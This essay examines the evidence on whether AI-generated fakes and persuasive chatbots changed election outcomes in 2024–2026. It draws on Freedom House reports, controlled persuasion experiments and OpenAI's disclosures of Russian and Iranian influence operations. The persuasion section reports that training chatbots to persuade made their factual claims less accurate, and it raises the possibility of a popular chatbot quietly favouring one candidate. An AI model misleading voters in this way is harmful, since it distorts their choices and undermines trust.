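Freedom House had attributed AI's small effect to slow adoption and to AI being one tool among many. Researchers who looked back at the whole year had more explanations to choose from, and more than one could be true.

The year's evidence fits the sceptics' argument of 2023 that finding an audience is harder than making a fake. According to Gilbert + Tobin, CETaS commissioned tracking of three of the best-known American deepfakes. One was a parody video in which Kamala Harris appeared to make derogatory remarks. The ten most influential accounts that shared it all belonged to prominent Americans with right-leaning views, none of whom seemed to be bots, and it peaked after Elon Musk reposted it. Another showed a Secret Service agent smirking during the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Three of its ten most influential sharers were news organisations and one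 was a fact-checking group, so some of its audience came from people who were debunking it. Meta took down about 20 new covert influence operations in 2024, and Clegg wrote that most of the networks it had disrupted had struggled to build a real audience.

But the difficulty of reaching a large audience can't be the whole explanation. Musk and Trump already have enormous followings, and the AI-generated content they shared still had no measurable effect on the election result.

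Cheap fakes explain part of the rest. On this account, AI added little because it mostly replaced methods that propagandists already had and that worked about as well. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a video of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi saying that Narendra Modi would not win. Kapoor and Narayanan reported that the News Literacy Project found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content in the United States, and that they were more than 20 times as common in Bangladesh. This doesn't imply that misinformation was harmless, since the edited video of Gandhi could mislead as many people as a deepfake of the same sentence.

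Voters are also hard to persuade by any method. Simon and Altay rely on extensive research on political campaigns, including a review of 40 field experiments in which advertising and personal contact had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. In a later experiment, researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, and the effects on turnout were small. It would be surprising if one fake clip had a much larger effect. According to Stockwell, people who watched deepfakes often already agreed with the message, so the fakes hardened partisan divisions more than they won over undecided voters.

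One survey seems to contradict this, since 48 percent of its US respondents felt that political deepfakes had influenced their vote. But people are poor judges of what influenced them. Simon and Altay note that studies in which people rate how persuasive a message is find much larger effects than studies that measure whether anyone's attitude changed.

Evidence about general elections may also not apply to primaries and local races, where voters have weaker loyalties and fewer fact-checkers are watching.

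Another explanation is that the warnings worked. In February 2024, dozens of technology companies signed an accord promising to help prevent deceptive AI content in elections. In the month before the US election, Meta's image generator blocked 590,000 requests for pictures of Trump, Biden, Harris and their running mates. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, interviewed campaign professionals and concluded that company policies had helped prevent misuse but that those norms were now crumbling (CDT 2025).

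The 590,000 refusals are hard to interpret because many of the requests were probably jokes, one person can make dozens of them, and a determined propagandist could use a different tool. Precautions probably stopped some casual fakes. They are much less likely to have stopped a wave of effective ones, because all year anyone could download models and run them without restrictions. Simon and Altay think the fears were exaggerated but concede that the concern may have done some good.

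### How much could have gone unnoticed

AI could still have changed votes without anyone detecting it. Simon and Altay think the evidence rules out strong effects, which would have left signs such as results that differed oddly from the polls. They accept that it does not rule out subtler effects.

A made-up example shows how large a "subtle" effect can be. Suppose that 1 million of 10 million voters see a fake, and that it makes 1 in 200 of them switch from one of two candidates to the other. Then 5,000 people, or 0.05 percent of voters, have changed their vote. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 10,000 votes, or 0.1 percentage points.

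No poll would detect an effect of 0.1 points. In a typical survey of 1,000 people, the margin of error on the gap between two candidates is about six points, and reducing it to 0.1 would take nearly four million respondents. But an effect that small could still decide a very close election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million, a margin of less than 0.01 points.

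The evidence therefore supports "no measurable impact" but not "no impact". But the example doesn't show that such an effect occurred. The 1 in 200 figure is invented and, given the advertising experiments, may be too high. The example also assumes that everyone who switches goes the same way. In a real campaign, fakes circulate on both sides, some annoy the people they are meant to win over, and they compete with thousands of honest and dishonest messages that use no AI. An effect this small could decide only a very close race, where almost any other factor, such as the weather, could also be decisive.

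With access to platforms' viewing records, researchers could find out who had seen a given fake and compare those people with similar people who had not. This would reduce the uncertainty, at least about how many people the fakes reached. Stockwell called for a legal requirement that platforms provide this kind of access.

### Whether to relax

The International Foundation for Electoral Systems, a nonprofit that helps countries run elections, argued against taking comfort from the 2024 findings in *Brave New Ballot*. It said that the amount of synthetic content is likely to grow soon, and that misusing AI can damage democracy in ways unrelated to who wins.

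There is already evidence for the second reason. In the UK campaign, people made deepfake pornography of female politicians, many of whom said it distressed them, and Stockwell warned that this could discourage women from standing. Some voters could not tell whether election material was authentic. In the United States, people claimed that Biden's televised address about leaving the race was fake, citing the colour of his skin. Simon and Altay largely agree about the harassment, and even think that the preoccupation with AI swinging elections distracts from it.

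Simon and Altay add that alarm can also do harm. Voters who constantly hear that AI is corrupting elections may stop trusting the results, and governments may pass sweeping laws that restrict legitimate speech. One British candidate received abuse after people concluded from an edited-looking profile picture that the candidate did not exist. But Simon and Altay concede that overreacting to AI may on average do less harm than underreacting, which supports much of what IFES asked for.

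The main disagreement is over whether a higher volume of AI content would matter. Simon and Altay still hold, as they did in 2023, that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, so they expect more synthetic content to change little. Stockwell attributed the lack of impact in 2024 primarily to the low volume of AI fakes compared with false statements from politicians and influencers, and secondarily to the audience's existing loyalties. If the low volume protected those elections, IFES is right to worry about AI fakes becoming more common. The 2024 counts can't settle this, because the volume was low nearly everywhere anyone measured it.

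## Whether the finding held in later elections

In the 2024 edition, Funk and colleagues wrote that AI did not "yet" seem to have made influence operations much stronger. There have been some signs of change since then. Researchers have shown that chatbots can shift voters' preferences in conversation, and OpenAI has caught two campaigns that reached much further than the ones it described in May 2024. Neither the research nor the campaigns provide evidence that AI has changed the result of an election.

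### Freedom House's next two editions

The main essay in Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025), "An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet", neither confirmed nor revised the judgement that AI had a minimal impact on electoral outcomes. The 2025 report was the natural place to do so, because it covered 72 countries from June 2024 to May 2025, a period that includes many of the votes that came too late for the 2024 edition, such as those in the United States and Romania. Kian Vesteinsson and Grant Baker, who wrote the essay, had also worked on the 2024 report.

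Vesteinsson and Baker did write that AI had helped to automate influence operations, "lowering their cost and increasing their efficiency". This is more definite than anything in the 2024 edition about what AI does for propagandists. But a campaign can become cheaper to run without persuading anyone, so AI could still have had a minimal impact on votes. Vesteinsson and Baker also listed misleading AI content among the common methods of manipulation, along with paid commenters, influencers with undisclosed government ties and websites that imitate trusted news outlets. These methods overlap, since the people running the imitation sites often use AI to mass-produce articles, which makes the sites look like larger operations than they are.

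The essay's strongest claim about the effect of AI-generated content concerns the aftermath of a terrorist attack in Kashmir in April 2025, not an election. Government-linked influencers and commenters in India and Pakistan posted waves of inflammatory AI-generated content, "drowning out reliable sources of news and information". The essay does not measure this effect, for example by estimating how much of what people saw was AI-generated.

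One key finding is that online spaces are "more manipulated than ever". It is based on scores for the index's question about content manipulation, which have fallen further over 15 years than scores for any of the other 20 questions. Most of those years came before ChatGPT, so AI is unlikely to explain the whole decline. In 2011, a government-funded public relations agency was already inventing journalists to spread propaganda for Bahrain. Part of the decline also comes from governments pressing online media to follow their line, which requires no technology. The latest changes were mixed, and government-linked manipulation seemed less common in Angola and Zimbabwe than the year before.

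Freedom House estimated that 70 percent of internet users lived in countries where the authorities deployed progovernment commentators, up from 66 percent in 2024. The rise is small, and one or two populous countries could account for it.

The 2026 edition, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), has even less on the subject. It is mainly about internet shutdowns in Iran and Russia and laws that require age checks on social media. The part about AI covers regulation on child protection, sexual harassment, labelling and impersonation. The report does not discuss AI in elections or influence operations, although its coverage period ran from June 2025 to May 2026.

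One of the cases on regulation bears on the liar's dividend. The Mexican state of San Luis Potosí made it a crime to intentionally spread AI-generated disinformation. In May 2026 the authorities used the law to detain two online journalists, apparently for covering a video in which gang members called the governor corrupt. The governor dismissed the video as AI-generated, and Vesteinsson did not say whether it was. If the video was real, the law helped a politician dismiss genuine footage and punish the people who reported on it.

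The silence on elections is not evidence that Freedom House has kept or dropped its 2024 view. The organisation had much less money by then. The US government had ended its funding for the project, and budget constraints had already led the 2025 edition to track fewer kinds of internet control. In 2026 Freedom House paused its coverage of 34 countries, which left 38. Those 38 have about 71 percent of the world's internet users, according to a talk by Vesteinsson published in *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet* (Hendrix, 2026). The 72 countries in the previous edition had 89 percent.

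The cut from 72 countries to 38 makes totals from 2026 nearly useless for comparison with earlier years. Percentages don't solve the problem, because Freedom House picked the 38 countries to represent a range of regions, regimes and types of control, not at random. For example, scores fell in 27 of 72 countries in 2025 (38 percent) and in 16 of 38 in 2026 (42 percent). Conditions may have worsened in more places, or the countries Freedom House kept may have been more likely to get worse. Following one country over time still works. The United States, for example, scored 73 in both editions.

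### Ghana and Germany

Freedom House made no overall judgement, so the evidence has to come from particular elections. Ghana elected a president in December 2024, less than two months after the 2024 report came out. Citing OpenAI's disclosures, Freedom House reported that before the vote a network of automated accounts posted messages written with ChatGPT on several social media platforms to promote the governing New Patriotic Party. The party lost, but the propaganda may still have won it some votes, and Freedom House gave no figure for how many Ghanaians saw the messages.

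There is similar evidence that propagandists used AI around Germany's election of February 2025. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors* lists a campaign called Helgoland Bite, in which Russian operators produced content about the election and criticised NATO. It also lists a network in the Philippines that generated political comments for Facebook and TikTok. These cases show that propagandists kept using AI after 2024, as nearly everyone had expected, but they don't show that voters paid attention.

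When OpenAI published detailed audience figures, they were mostly small. In October 2024 it gave a Russian operation known as Stop News a 3 on the six-point Breakout Scale, higher than any of the five operations it had disclosed that May. A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that one of the operation's main X accounts had 172 followers and that none of the account's posts had more than four retweets. The operation's videos, presented by an AI newsreader, did somewhat better. Its YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, and one TikTok video had 63,300. But OpenAI found no sign that other people had shared the videos or that news media had cited them.

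Outside researchers cannot easily check such accounts. Before Georgia's October 2024 election, police raided the homes of two researchers from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, who had studied online influence operations in the country.

### Chatbots that argue with voters

In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that he was worried about models that persuade people in one-on-one conversation. Most of the evidence from 2024 is about fake clips and mass-produced posts instead. Two large sets of experiments, published in *Nature* and *Science* in December 2025, tested such conversations directly.

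*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. Each participant exchanged three to five rounds of messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of the two leading candidates. A further experiment used the same approach on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. Because assignment was random, a difference between the groups afterwards must come from the conversation, an advantage that no study of the 2024 deepfakes had.

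People moved towards the candidate they had liked less. In the United States, the chatbot for Harris moved Trump supporters about 4 points on a 100-point scale of preference, and the chatbot for Trump moved Harris supporters about 1.5 points. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were around 10 points. Roughly a third of the effect remained after more than a month. These effects are larger than those researchers usually find for video advertisements.

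This weakens one of the explanations for why so little happened in 2024. Simon and Altay had argued that voters are hard to persuade by any method, relying partly on experiments with advertising. Conversation seems to persuade voters better than advertising does. The American experiment also ran before the November 2024 election, with the models of the time, so AI could already shift some voters' preferences that year. Propagandists mostly weren't using it to hold conversations with voters, or couldn't get voters to sit through them.

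In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. They had 76,977 people discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models, some of them specially trained to persuade. This training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and better instructions to the model raised it by up to 27 percent. Larger models were also more persuasive, but Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the gain at only about 1.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in computing power. A propagandist may therefore gain more from training a modest model to persuade than from access to the largest one.

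Tailoring the message to the individual also mattered less than training or instructions, which fits what Simon, Altay and Mercier had argued in 2023. Altman was right to worry about conversation, and the sceptics were right to doubt that personalisation would make it persuasive. The models persuaded people with information, and the most persuasive ones made the most factual claims. But Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. According to Vargiu and Nai, inaccuracy was a particular problem in the *Nature* experiments when chatbots argued for right-wing positions.

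An effect found in a study like this may not appear in a campaign. Nature Asia (2025) noted that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that it is unclear whether the results carry over to real politics. Knowing this may have made some people wary, so a disguised chatbot could be more persuasive. But people in a study have agreed to take part and are usually paid to finish, whereas a voter can ignore an unwanted political message. Voters also hear from the other side, their friends and the news during a campaign. And a shift on a preference scale need not change a vote, since someone whose view of Harris rises from 20 to 24 out of 100 will still vote for Trump.

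The overall effect depends heavily on how many voters are reached. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a campaign gets 2 in every 100 voters to have a conversation that moves them by 4 points, and a third of the effect lasts until election day. The average shift across all voters would be less than 0.03 points on the scale. If half of all voters had such a conversation, the average shift would be about 0.7 points, which could matter in a close race. A covert operation would have great difficulty reaching half the electorate, but a popular chatbot that leaned towards one candidate would not, because people already go to it with questions.

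*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a follow-up paper from June 2026, suggests that AI's ability to persuade and its reach are both growing. In its first study, AI competed with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions, and it out-persuaded the experts. The paper also cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. According to the paper, hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. These conversations can shift political views, though most chatbots are not trying to win votes for anyone. Difficulty finding an audience limited the fakes of 2024, but it may protect elections less if voters are increasingly talking to AI anyway.

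### Two campaigns that got through

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian campaign that had used ChatGPT. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 out of 6 for impact and the Iranian one 4. Few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks score above 2, and none of the five it disclosed in May 2024 did.

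The Russian campaign, which OpenAI called Dark Clark, mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators appear to have controlled a think tank, the Social Research Center, through an invented leader named Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the center presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America, and that local people did research for it, apparently without knowing who was behind it.

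During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the campaign's operators released a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and shut off the water to La Paz. The government issued a denial. In Ecuador, the operators spread fake audio of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. Fact-checkers there also debunked a video claiming that the government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine.

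The campaign reached furthest through a hoax in Peru. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed one of the events. After a Polish report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed to support Bandera from entering the country.

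This is a big change from 2024, but we can learn fairly little about AI from the high rating. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of their work. The think tank's staff produced most of its material themselves, and impersonating a school authority doesn't require a language model. The operators also took credit for events they had not caused, so their reports are unreliable evidence of what they achieved. OpenAI did look for outside evidence, and the denials are public, but they show that officials thought the rumours were worth answering, not how many people believed them.

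The Iranian campaign has the lower rating but is better evidence that AI can strengthen propaganda. Its operators invented at least seven journalists and used AI to pitch and polish long articles, mainly about the war between the United States and Iran. Almost 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets, most of them small or medium-sized. Middle East Monitor, a British website, published at least 21. Some placements were less impressive. One false author posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can sign up and post without an editor reviewing it beforehand.

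Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that an operation like this would have struggled to do so a few years ago. Bahrain's invented journalists show that the tactic is old, but here AI seems to have removed a real obstacle, the kind of improvement that Funk and colleagues had not yet seen in 2024. However, Johnson reported that the stories often drew few comments or reactions on social media. The ratings may not reflect this, because a campaign can score highly by getting into the news media even if few people read the articles.

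Two campaigns are also too few to establish a trend. Four months earlier, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two clusters of accounts, probably from China. Neither reached a meaningful audience beyond its own accounts. The Russians did try to influence domestic politics in Argentina and Bolivia, and they drew a denial from a water company's owners, but none of the Russian or Iranian successes that OpenAI described was a shift in votes.
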